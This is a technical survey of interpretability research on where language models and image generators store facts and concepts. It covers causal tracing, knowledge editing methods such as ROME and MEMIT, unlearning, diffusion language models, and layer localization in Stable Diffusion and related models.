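Causal tracing identifies, almost by definition, the components that carry a fact, though there are doubts about the noise it uses. There is some evidence that these components also store the fact, since holding MLP layers at their corrupted values removed the effect of earlier layers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a restored component may only pass the fact on, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. Editing a fact where it is stored seems like common sense, but hardly anyone had tested that assumption separately before 2023.

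The conclusion is about individual facts, so a test has to use facts whose traces peak at different layers. Agreement between averages isn't enough, because middle layers might have high average tracing effects and be good places to write new information for unrelated reasons. The conclusion also fits poorly with Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle layer can hold any fact equally well. If that is true, the exact peak within that range should matter little for editing.

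### Testing the argument fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran this test on the 28-layer model GPT-J, using 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly. Common editing methods changed layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, the researchers applied ROME separately at nine layers from the first to the last. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer, their rewrite score is

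$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.96 scores about 0.96. They compared the score with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer, which is the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five adjacent MLP layers.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression on rewrite scores, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Both together explained 94.8 percent, 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

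Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. With so many scores near the maximum, tracing also had little variation left to explain. Success on paraphrases is a fairer test because the layer explained only 27.9 percent of its variation, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

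A trace might be more useful for strengthening or erasing a true answer than for inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five tasks, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT (a successor that spreads an edit over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers.

| Task | Goal | Most that tracing added to the variance explained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model give a chosen false answer | 0.2 |
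| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave under noise | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of the true answer | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of the true answer | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it give the true answer despite noise in the subject | 3.2 |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it was included because it reproduces the conditions of causal tracing almost exactly. Even under those conditions, the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the tracing results did.

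The result also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers located facts by setting vectors to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing added only 0.2 points even on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, where it should be most informative. Hase and colleagues note that their evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

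*Does Localization Inform Editing?* concludes that causal tracing still has some use, since it correctly pointed to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. According to the paper, tracing shows where a model carries a fact during a run, but this doesn't establish where changing the weights would alter the answer.

### Overriding a fact without removing it

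An edit can succeed at a layer that seems to have little to do with the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Because the residual stream is a sum, a strong new contribution from one layer can outweigh the old ones. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the logit for "Paris", and an edit makes a sixth layer add 8 to the logit for "Rome". The answer changes even though the five original contributions remain.

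This would require layers to be partly interchangeable, and the evidence for that is disputed. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that one can exchange a transformer's layers with little change in behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

If edits do work by outweighing the old fact, a successful edit is little evidence that the fact has been removed. Outweighing it may be good enough for an outdated fact, but not for private or copyrighted material, which someone might still extract. Rewrite scores can't distinguish overriding from removal, since an edit that only overrides the old answer can get a perfect score. Patil and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that they could recover the original answers after an edit, both from the residual stream at intermediate layers and by rephrasing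 the question.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) based a reply to Hase and colleagues on this distinction. They argue that causal tracing and attribution patching tend to select components that strongly affect the output, and that these components often extract a fact instead of supplying it. Editing the extraction step blocks one route to the answer but leaves the fact available through other routes. They propose finding the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's vector, the enrichment stage described in 2023, and editing only those layers.

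Their main dataset contained 1,567 athletes in three sports, and they used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from a model's internal vectors, and chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. Probing doesn't work for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories, so there they used path patching to find the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLP layers that feed those components. In both cases they fine-tuned only the selected components, and matched the number of trainable parameters across most of the methods they compared.

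When the researchers changed the sports that models associated with selected athletes, only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the alternatives by more than 40 percent. The researchers also tried to bring the old facts back by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. In models edited using causal tracing, probes could also still detect the original sport in early layers, with accuracy peaking at almost 100 percent.

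This is good evidence that knowing how a model recalls facts can help in removing them, but it is less general than the headline figures suggest. The retraining result is based on one task, because in the others the old facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever components had been edited. When the task was to change the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, most methods did about equally well. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model still uses it.

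The reply also doesn't overturn the earlier result. Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. They also selected layers for groups of facts, and didn't test whether differences between individual facts predict the best layer for each. Both studies are consistent with the view that the choice of layer matters a great deal and that a fact's tracing peak is a poor basis for choosing one.

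### Recall and editing in newer models

Most of this work used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Llama behaved like GPT, with the largest effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, the largest effects at that token came from early attention layers, concentrated in the fourth. These two models aren't independent examples, because DeepSeek's developers made theirs by training a Qwen model on the outputs of a larger model.

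In a second test, the researchers held these attention layers at their corrupted values, and the effect of restoring the clean vector barely fell, contradicting the first result. Choe and colleagues conclude that this test fails to suppress attention properly. They report that a stronger test, which sets the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero, supports a leading role for attention. Redundant routes to the same fact, as in the OR arrangement, could also explain the conflicting results.

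Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give reason to doubt that Qwen models in general store facts in attention. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main early site was again in the MLP layers at the last subject token, with a smaller contribution from early attention. The two studies used models of different sizes, and one used a version trained to follow instructions, so either difference could explain the different results. Park and Jo also found the same MLP site in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in two masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks.

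Park and Jo also measured where editing works best by writing 500 facts at a time with MEMIT. The best positions agreed with the traces, but the best layers overlapped with the traced layers without matching them exactly. They therefore chose the layers to edit by testing them, citing Hase and colleagues as a reason. Other studies skip tracing altogether. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

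### When a model stores two answers

If edits can leave the old fact in place, a model may contain two incompatible answers to one question. Contradictory training documents can have the same effect. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately created such conflicts. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that changed only one detail, either the university or the employer. They then continued training GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-4B, OPT-2.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on these texts. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

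They tracked the models' predictions with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final layer. In GPT-2 XL, both versions' predictions became more certain at the same rate until layer 40 of 48. After that, predictions from the version without contradictions became still more certain, while the other version's probability began to split between competing answers. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

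Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the answer by copying activations from the version without contradictions into the version with them, one attention layer at a time. In GPT-2 XL, patching layer 44 worked best for the invented people, switching the answer in 21.4 percent of cases. Patching the same layer switched the answer in only 9.4 percent of conflicts about real people and events. Patching selected attention heads worked better than patching whole layers. Heads that specialized in one of the two competing facts were much more common for invented people, which may help explain why the layer 44 patch worked more often for them.

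The researchers found no heads that settle conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts. That would fit the idea that an edit adds a new fact alongside the old one instead of replacing it, although these conflicts came from ordinary training, not edits. At the end of the prompt, the two answers begin to compete in the late layers. The weights that store them could be in much earlier layers, because the patches changed only the last position and left the processing of the person's name untouched.

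## What language-model tools assume and what image generators change

The experiments on facts in GPT models relied on five properties of language models:

1. Every layer adds its output to a residual stream, so the final vector is a sum.
2. A linear map turns that vector into scores for named outputs, such as "Paris" and "Rome".
3. One forward pass produces the answer.
4. There is a token position at which to look for the fact, such as the last token of the subject.
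5. A second prompt, or a noisy copy of the first, removes the fact and leaves the rest of the task alone.

Direct logit attribution relies on the first two assumptions. Activation patching needs only two runs whose internal vectors match in shape and a way to score the result. An image generator's design determines how many of these assumptions hold.

| Assumption | UNet with cross-attention | DiT with cross-attention | DiT with joint attention |
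|---|---|---|---|
| Additive residual stream | Only in stretches | Yes, at a fixed step | Yes, at a fixed step, with text and image streams |
| Linear read-out into named outputs | No | Linear, but without names | Linear, but without names |
| Single forward pass | No | No | No |
| Token position to trace | In the prompt only | In the prompt only | In the prompt, but the content can move to other tokens |
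| Clean baseline prompt | Partly | Partly | Partly, and the pooled vector needs changing too |

### Which sums survive

The gates in a DiT leave the sum over layers intact. In the notation of *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), lightly adapted, block $k$ performs the update

$$x^{k} = x^{k-1} + \alpha^{k} \odot F^{k}(x^{k-1})$$

where $F^k$ is the block's computation and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A small network computes the gate $\alpha^k$ from the noise level and the conditioning. Applying the rule to all $N$ blocks in turn gives

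$$x^{N} = x^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha^{k} \odot F^{k}(x^{k-1})$$

This has one term per block, as in a language model. The gates do not depend on $x$, so they are constant for a given prompt and denoising step, as Mazur and colleagues point out for FLUX. One can therefore fold a gate into a head's output matrix, which turns $W_{OV}$ into $\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,W_{OV}$.

Because the gate changes between steps, a head no longer has one fixed OV circuit. Suppose a head writes $(2,2)$ before the gate. A gate of $(0.5, 0)$ at one step turns this into $(1,0)$, while a gate of $(1, 3)$ at another turns it into $(2,6)$, which points in quite a different direction. FLUX's gates also depend on the pooled CLIP vector, so patching from one prompt to another can give different results depending on whether the experimenter copies the head's output before or after the gate.

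Cross-attention has an even simpler structure. If $\tau_j$ is the text encoder's vector for prompt token $j$, a head writes the following at image position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \tau_j$$

With the attention pattern $A$ frozen, the write is exactly linear in the text embedding. It is a sum of one term per token, so the contributions of "airplane" and "Gogh" can be separated exactly. Each term is the contribution of a token's embedding, not of the word alone, because the text encoder has already mixed each token with the ones before it.

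The denoising network never changes $\tau_j$, so an earlier layer can affect a later cross-attention head only through that head's query, which comes from the image. K-composition and V-composition through the text are therefore impossible. $W_K\tau_j$ and $W_V\tau_j$ are also the same at every denoising step, so a change to either matrix alters the text's keys or values in the same way throughout generation.

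That holds for UNets as well as DiTs, but the rest of a UNet fits the assumptions of language-model tools less well. Elhage and colleagues noted that a completely linear residual stream is unusual, since even ResNets, the closest widely used architecture, apply nonlinear functions on the stream or whenever a layer reads from it. Path expansion also requires all movement between positions to be linear once the attention patterns are frozen. A UNet doesn't meet this requirement because its convolutional blocks mix neighbouring positions inside a nonlinear computation.

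Changes of resolution cause a separate problem, because they leave no single vector to which all the layers contribute. Downsampling merges neighbouring cells into a coarser grid, and the skip connections later concatenate fine-scale vectors with upsampled ones instead of adding them. Resampling can be linear, so one could still trace a single term through it by hand.

Patching still works, because two runs of the same UNet have vectors of the same shape at every layer. Subtracting a layer's input from its output also isolates what that layer adds. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for a cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5, recording the difference at six points in a 50-step run.

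### Outputs without names

A DiT's last operation is also linear, apart from normalization, so its noise estimate is a sum with one term per block. But no entry of this estimate corresponds to "Van Gogh", so a researcher can compute exactly what a head adds to it without knowing whether the head made the picture look more like a Van Gogh. Finding out requires finishing the generation, decoding the latent and evaluating the image with CLIP or a vision-language model, and all of these stages are nonlinear.

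When a score such as CLIP's replaces logits, the effects of single components no longer sum to the whole. The score also lacks the contrast that makes the logit difference selective. One can subtract the CLIP score for a rival caption, but a component that simply ruins the picture may change both scores by different amounts.

Yes-or-no judgements are worse in one respect, because they can make components appear to interact when they do not. Suppose two components each add 2 to an internal signal for a cat, and the judge reports a cat whenever the signal reaches 3. Removing either component makes the cat disappear, and if both are removed, restoring only one does not bring it back. The components look like the AND arrangement, although their contributions only add. With a threshold of 1, they would look like an OR.

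Real generators seem to have thresholds. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) slightly weakened the text signal in Qwen-Image. Most pictures barely changed, but a few lost the requested object entirely and became portraits of a person. Stronger guidance largely brought the objects back.

The choice of score can also determine whether a component appears to matter. In the same study, the researchers disabled 360 of the model's 1,440 attention heads for the last 80 percent of the denoising steps. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks for requested objects and their attributes, fell only from 76.1 to 74.7, while HPSv3, which predicts human preferences, fell from 9.56 to 8.76. Researchers using only GenEval to localize function would have concluded that those heads were nearly irrelevant.

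Human judges avoid some of these problems, but labelling by hand takes more work and is somewhat noisy. In five of Mazur and colleagues' experiments, three people labelled the images without knowing the condition. Their pairwise agreement was between 0.71 and 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### One step feeds the next

In a denoiser, the output of one pass becomes part of the input to the next. For rectified flow, the simplest sampler with step size $\eta$ computes

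$$z' = z - \eta\, v(z)$$

where $v$ is the network's output. Shrink the latent to a single number, take two steps of size 0.5, and let $v = z + u$, where $u$ is what one component adds in the last layer. Now raise $u$ by 1 in the first step only. The latent after that step is lower by 0.5. In the second step the network reads this lower latent, its output falls by 0.5, and subtracting half of that adds 0.25 back. The final latent has changed by −0.25.

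Within the first step, the component's entire effect is direct, because it wrote straight to the output. Over the whole generation, an effect of −0.5 reached the end through the sampler alone, and an effect of +0.25 passed through the network again, including the same component on its second run. Both descriptions are reasonable. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses the term "path-specific effect" for an effect along a designated part of a model's computation. For a denoiser, designating that part requires specifying steps as well as layers.

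Redundancy between steps adds to the difficulty. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) found that layers 10 to 25 of a video generator computed nearly the same features across 50 steps. With fine-tuning, the model could skip its middle layers in all but the first five steps. Ablating such a layer at one step might well do little harm because other steps supply the same information, which would be the OR arrangement across steps.

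An experimenter can at least treat every layer at every step as a separate component. *Meltdown* (2026) did this in a transformer that generates 3D shapes from point clouds, patching 19 activations in each of 32 blocks at each of 8 steps, or 4,864 patches per random seed. Restoring the cross-attention output rescued a failed shape only in block 4 at one particular step. Restoring the residual stream worked equally well in all 28 blocks of what the paper calls the propagation zone. Patching across steps can therefore be precise, but it still does not distinguish components that supply information from those that carry it.

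Classifier-free guidance doubles the bookkeeping. If a patch changes the prompted estimate by $\delta_c$ and the unprompted one by $\delta_u$, the guided estimate changes by

$$(1+w)\,\delta_c - w\,\delta_u$$

At $w=4$, guidance multiplies the effect of a patch applied only to the prompted pass by five. If the experimenter patches both passes and the effects are equal, the guidance strength cancels and the effect is unchanged. The same layer could look five times as important in one study as in another for this reason alone.

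### Where to look, and compared with what

Researchers tracing a language model can average results over many prompts at the last subject token, because they can locate that token in each prompt. Image patches have no equivalent position. If the prompt is "an airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the airplane's position in the picture depends on the starting noise, and the style has no single position. Researchers can instead trace the text side, or replace the activations at all image positions together and lose the spatial detail.

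Researchers can still use paired prompts if both runs start from the same noise. Even then the two pictures may differ in layout, so copying a vector at one grid cell can put part of an airplane where the other picture has sky. The empty prompt, which guidance already uses, isn't a neutral baseline. Qwen-Image drew portraits from it, like the ones Li and colleagues saw when the text signal failed, so an experiment with that baseline partly measures the difference between the requested object and a person.

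### The four blocks of joint attention

With subscripts $i$ for image and $t$ for text, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, multiply out the queries and keys of joint attention:

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q_i \\ Q_t \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} K_i^T & K_t^T \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} Q_iK_i^T & Q_iK_t^T \\ Q_tK_i^T & Q_tK_t^T \end{bmatrix}$$

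Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, so each attention head has a 4,429 by 4,429 table of scores. The names for the off-diagonal blocks vary between papers. Here, "text to image" means that information moves from text to image, so the queries come from the image.

| Block | Scores | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Image to image | $Q_iK_i^T$ | Spatial layout, like self-attention in a UNet |
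| Text to image | $Q_iK_t^T$ | Brings the prompt into the picture, like cross-attention in a UNet |
| Image to text | $Q_tK_i^T$ | Updates the text tokens from the picture; no counterpart in a UNet |
| Text to text | $Q_tK_t^T$ | Mostly each token attending to itself |

The text-to-image block of the attention matrix resembles a UNet's cross-attention, but its weights are normalized differently. Softmax runs along each whole row, so an image patch divides its attention between text and other patches, whereas in a UNet's cross-attention the weights on the text always sum to one.

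The values differ as well, because the text tokens have a residual stream of their own, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes. For the text part of a head's write, the formula becomes

$$h_i^{\ell} = \sum_j A_{ij}^{\ell}\, W_{OV}^{\ell}\, t_j^{\ell-1}$$

with normalization and gates folded into the weights. The write is still linear in $t_j^{\ell-1}$, the text vector that enters block $\ell$. But this vector now includes what earlier blocks added to it, some of which came from the image. Information can go from a word to a patch, back to a different word, and on to other patches, so all three kinds of composition are possible again.

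Li and colleagues found such a detour. Qwen-Image's text encoder wraps each prompt in a fixed chat format, so the denoising network receives the prompt's tokens followed by five template tokens that only mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. These five tokens enter the network with almost no information about the prompt. When the researchers replaced them with their average over 100 other prompts, the median similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.99. Yet on GenEval prompts, they received 76 percent of the attention from image patches to text.

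To see how the template tokens get their content, the researchers ran a single denoising step on the prompt "An apple" in a distilled version of the model, trained to work in very few steps. Preventing the template tokens from reading the prompt left the apple largely intact. Preventing them from reading the image patches had little effect when done only in the first block, but erased the apple when done in the first two. The researchers conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image patches in the first block, that the template tokens read it from the patches in the second, and that later layers mostly read it from the template tokens.

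They also copied attention heads from a run on "A banana" into the apple run. Copying the heads that attended most to the prompt first did not transfer the banana, but about 18 percent of the heads were enough when they started with those that attended least. Tracing only the token "apple" through the later blocks would have meant looking at the wrong position.

Evidence from FLUX seems to conflict with this. *QK-Edit* (2026) set each block of the attention table to zero in turn. FLUX failed to produce a proper image without the text-to-image block, but removing the image-to-text block made a negligible difference. The disagreement may arise because FLUX has no chat template, and the importance of image-to-text attention could easily vary between models. The FLUX test also relies on a few example pictures rather than a measured effect.

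Joint attention also makes some patches incoherent. Shin and colleagues point out that copying a whole attention table between runs on different prompts pairs one prompt's text weights with the other prompt's value vectors. They avoid this by copying only the image queries and keys. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that methods that depend on a separate cross-attention module do not transfer well to joint-attention models.

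### Text models that denoise

Image generators differ from GPT in so many ways that when a tool fails on them, the failure alone is not enough to tell which difference caused it. Masked diffusion language models help to separate the causes. They are transformers that output text, so they keep the residual stream, the unembedding matrix and the named tokens, but they generate text differently from GPT. The model starts from a row of mask tokens, predicts all of them at each step and fills in some, and its attention runs in both directions.

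Park and Jo found the same early MLP site in diffusion language models as in ordinary language models, but measured a weaker effect there. They compared LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the model its developers built it from. To rule out differences in confidence, they grouped facts by the probability that each model gave the right answer. For facts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, restoring the best site recovered 76 percent of the lost probability in Llama but 19 percent in LLaDA, and 66 percent in Qwen but 41 percent in Dream. Recovery was lower in the diffusion model in every group, which suggests that it spreads recall over more components.

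Gradient-based attribution and the removal of MLP layers gave almost the same ranking of layers as tracing. However, Park and Jo traced only a single forward pass, with the answer still masked, because repeated denoising would have mixed the contributions of different steps. The agreement with GPT therefore shows that changing the training and attention does not move the site. It remains unknown what tracing would find across a whole generation.

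Editing did involve the whole process. Park and Jo used MEMIT to edit 200 facts at each answer length from one to four tokens. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the complete new answer.

| Tokens in the answer | Llama | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
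| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

This problem didn't show up on CounterFact because about 98 percent of its answers are a single token for LLaDA. The researchers had fitted the value vector with every answer token masked. During generation, however, the model fills in one token and then has to complete a partly filled answer, which the edit was not optimized for. When Park and Jo revealed one correct token, the model got at least one remaining token wrong in 33 to 53 percent of the cases that had been right when fully masked. One edit meant to produce "trance" produced "dance" instead.

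The correction includes partly revealed answers in the search for the value vector, without changing which layers are edited or the weight formula. It also uses more optimization steps, but that isn't why it works. With the same number of steps but only fully masked answers, LLaDA reached 39 percent on four-token answers, compared with 73 percent for the full correction.

Some differences between diffusion language models and GPT do not come from denoising. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA by masking the subject instead of adding noise. Restoring the first attention layer alone recovered 24 percent of the lost probability, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 alone recovered 78 percent, and restoring both recovered 94 percent. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words, such as "is owned by", the first attention layer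 kept 84 percent of its effect.

In GPT, attention covers only earlier words, so the subject's vector at this stage does not depend on the relation that follows. In LLaDA, attention runs in both directions and the vector does depend on the relation, so an edit fitted to one wording may fail on a paraphrase or a question asked in reverse. This problem would exist even if LLaDA generated its answer in one step. Guo, Mao and Guo fitted their edits to several masked versions of each statement, in both directions. Correct answers to reverse questions rose from 22 to 63 percent, whereas published editors for GPT-style models gained less than three points.

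Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared circuits in an autoregressive model with those in the diffusion model made from it. They used EAP-IG to select the 1,000 strongest connections in each model. On a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the circuit's average depth was layer 16.5 in Qwen and 4.8 in Dream, the diffusion model made from Qwen, and the two circuits shared under 1 percent of their combined connections. On the indirect-object task, the average depth changed little, from 17.5 to 20.4.

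Kong and colleagues say that circuits for tasks like the second, which need only the preceding text, are largely preserved or modestly changed. That seems generous, since the overlap there was only 19 percent, less than the 22.5 percent for a fill-in-the-gap task whose circuit moved sharply towards early layers. They also caution that conversion changes both the training data and the objective, so no single factor explains the shift.

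On balance, denoising does not by itself prevent localization. When a denoising model still uses a transformer to generate text, tracing finds a recognizable but weaker site, and the main failure that Park and Jo attribute to repeated steps has a fairly simple remedy. This suggests much of the extra difficulty with image generators comes from their architecture and outputs. The comparison is limited because a masked language model normally keeps a token once it has filled it in, while an image generator revises the whole latent at every step. An image edit fitted at one noise level may therefore have to work at many others, unless it changes only how cross-attention processes the fixed text.

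## Causal tracing and prompt swapping in UNet models

In October 2023, Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, the first direct transfer of the method from language models to image generators. The results differed considerably from those for GPT. Many layers of the UNet could restore a damaged style or object, but only one layer of the text encoder could. In 2024 a second team, including several of the same researchers, found that the text-encoder result does not hold in newer models. By giving a few UNet layers a different prompt, they also traced the UNet's knowledge to a much smaller set of layers than causal tracing had.

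### Tracing Stable Diffusion

In the first study, Basu and colleagues used prompts about four kinds of attribute: objects, style, colour and action. They left out number and viewpoint because Stable Diffusion often gets these wrong. Following the method Meng and colleagues had used with GPT, they compared clean, corrupted and restored runs of each prompt. They corrupted a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" by adding noise to the embeddings of the words that name the attribute, here "Van Gogh". They then restored one layer at a time, replacing its activation at every denoising step with the one from the same step of the clean run.

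The effect of a layer is the gain in CLIP score over the corrupted picture:

$$\text{CLIP-S}(\text{restored}, c) - \text{CLIP-S}(\text{corrupted}, c)$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so the researchers compared layers by the first alone. But pictures that matched the caption scored only slightly higher than pictures that did not. To choose a cut-off, the researchers asked people to judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute. They picked the layers that worked on all the prompts, averaged the CLIP score for each of these layers, and used the lowest average as the cut-off. A layer that scores above it counts as causal.

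Causal layers were spread throughout the UNet, most densely on the upsampling side, and their locations differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle block brought back only actions. Despite that exception, Basu and colleagues concluded that cross-attention layers are not causally important and that much of the knowledge is in the self-attention and residual layers. This conclusion is surprising because the prompt enters the network only through cross-attention.

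Copying the clean activations at every step probably explains part of this, because they come from a run that is already generating the right picture. After a few steps, that run's latent contains something like Van Gogh's brushwork, and any layer that processes the latent may carry that style.

In Stable Diffusion, for example, the first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so no text has reached it within a single pass. If both runs start from the same noise, the layer's output at the first step is identical in both, and restoring it there changes nothing. Restoring it can bring back the style only from the second step on, by copying in information from the clean run's partly generated image. This would show that the layer's output carries style information, but it is little evidence that the layer's weights store any.

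Another of the study's experiments supports the same conclusion. When the researchers added noise to the whole text embedding, restoring certain layers still brought the picture close to the original. They note that these layers can bypass the prompt completely. These layers must therefore be supplying much more than one attribute.

In the text encoder, they traced individual token positions as well as layers. For all four attributes, the only site that passed was the first self-attention layer at the last subject token. GPT's early site was also at the last subject token, but in the middle MLP layers.

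The site may be so early because the UNet uses every text token, and the tokens after "Gogh" draw on its vector throughout the encoder. Repairing "Gogh" in the first layer also repairs what those tokens take from it, whereas by the eighth layer they have already drawn on the corrupted vector many times. If this explanation is right, the first layer is the best place to intervene whether or not it holds any knowledge about Van Gogh.

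### Newer models without the site

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on more models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the same single site in its text encoder as version 1.5, but SDXL and DeepFloyd had no such site. The researchers suggest that the site appears only when a generator uses a single CLIP text encoder. DeepFloyd uses T5, and SDXL has two encoders.

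SDXL may have a simpler explanation. If the noise damages both text encoders, restoring a layer in one still leaves the UNet with a corrupted version of the prompt from the other. This would be the AND arrangement, in which restoring only one of two necessary components has no effect, so tracing could miss a site that exists in each encoder.

Causal layers were dense in Stable Diffusion's UNet but made up only about 5 percent of the layers in SDXL's. In DeepFloyd's UNet, no single layer had a strong effect.

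### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Tracing therefore gave no answer that held across models. The replacement, LocoGen, works only on cross-attention layers and needs no noise. It uses two prompts, an original such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and a target such as "a painting", with text embeddings $c$ and $c'$. If the UNet has $M$ cross-attention layers, the procedure is as follows:

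1. Choose a width $m$ and take a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers.
2. Generate a picture in which the layers in the window compute their keys and values from $c'$, while all the others use $c$. The swap applies at every denoising step.
3. Repeat for many prompts and average the CLIP scores. For styles and objects, measure the match with the original prompt and pick the window with the lowest average. For facts, the target prompt gives the correct answer ("Prince Charles" for "the British monarch"), so measure the match with the target and pick the highest.
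4. Use the smallest $m$ for which the best window passes a threshold.

LocoGen has only $M - m + 1$ windows to try. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a width of five gives 66 windows, compared with about 12 million ways to choose any five layers. Because LocoGen tries only these windows, it can't find layers that act together but are far apart.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style starts at | Objects start at | Facts start at | Width $m$ |
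|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | 3 |

The published paper is inconsistent in some cases about how many layers one has to change. For SDXL, the main text gives three for style and facts and five for objects. However, a figure caption gives five for facts, and an appendix gives five for the model as a whole. For style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main text gives two and the appendix three. The starting layers are the same throughout.

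In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two style layers are on the upsampling side of the UNet, and the two for objects and facts include the layer in the middle block. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, so each artist's style would have to be located separately. Swapping the prompt changed Van Gogh's style when the swap started at layer 12 and Monet's when it started at layer 16. For facts, the starting layer was 6 for the British monarch and 12 for the US president.

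OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator. Because its sites match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more than training data. This is weak evidence, since fine-tuning starts from existing weights and could easily leave the sites where they were. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar UNet but a different text encoder. Its sites for objects and facts are in different places from those in 1.5.

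The researchers also asked five people to compare original and altered pictures from four of the models, 132 pairs in all. They report that LocoGen's layers had the intended effect in 92.58 percent of ratings. This counts any rating above 1 on a five-point scale, where 1 meant that the attribute had not changed at all. Ratings of 4 or 5 were much less common for style:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher (%) | Rated 4 or 5 (%) |
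|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3 | 37.5 |
| Objects | 92.2 | 62.2 |
| Facts | 100.0 | 86.7 |

All the altered pictures came from swaps at the chosen layers, so the ratings can't show that other layers would have done worse. The evidence that they do worse comes from the CLIP scores for the different windows.

### Why the two methods disagree about cross-attention

Causal tracing found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, while LocoGen found that two of them can control an artist's style. Both results can be right because the methods intervene differently. Causal tracing restores clean information to one layer while the others still receive a corrupted prompt, whereas LocoGen replaces the correct prompt in several layers and leaves it in the rest.

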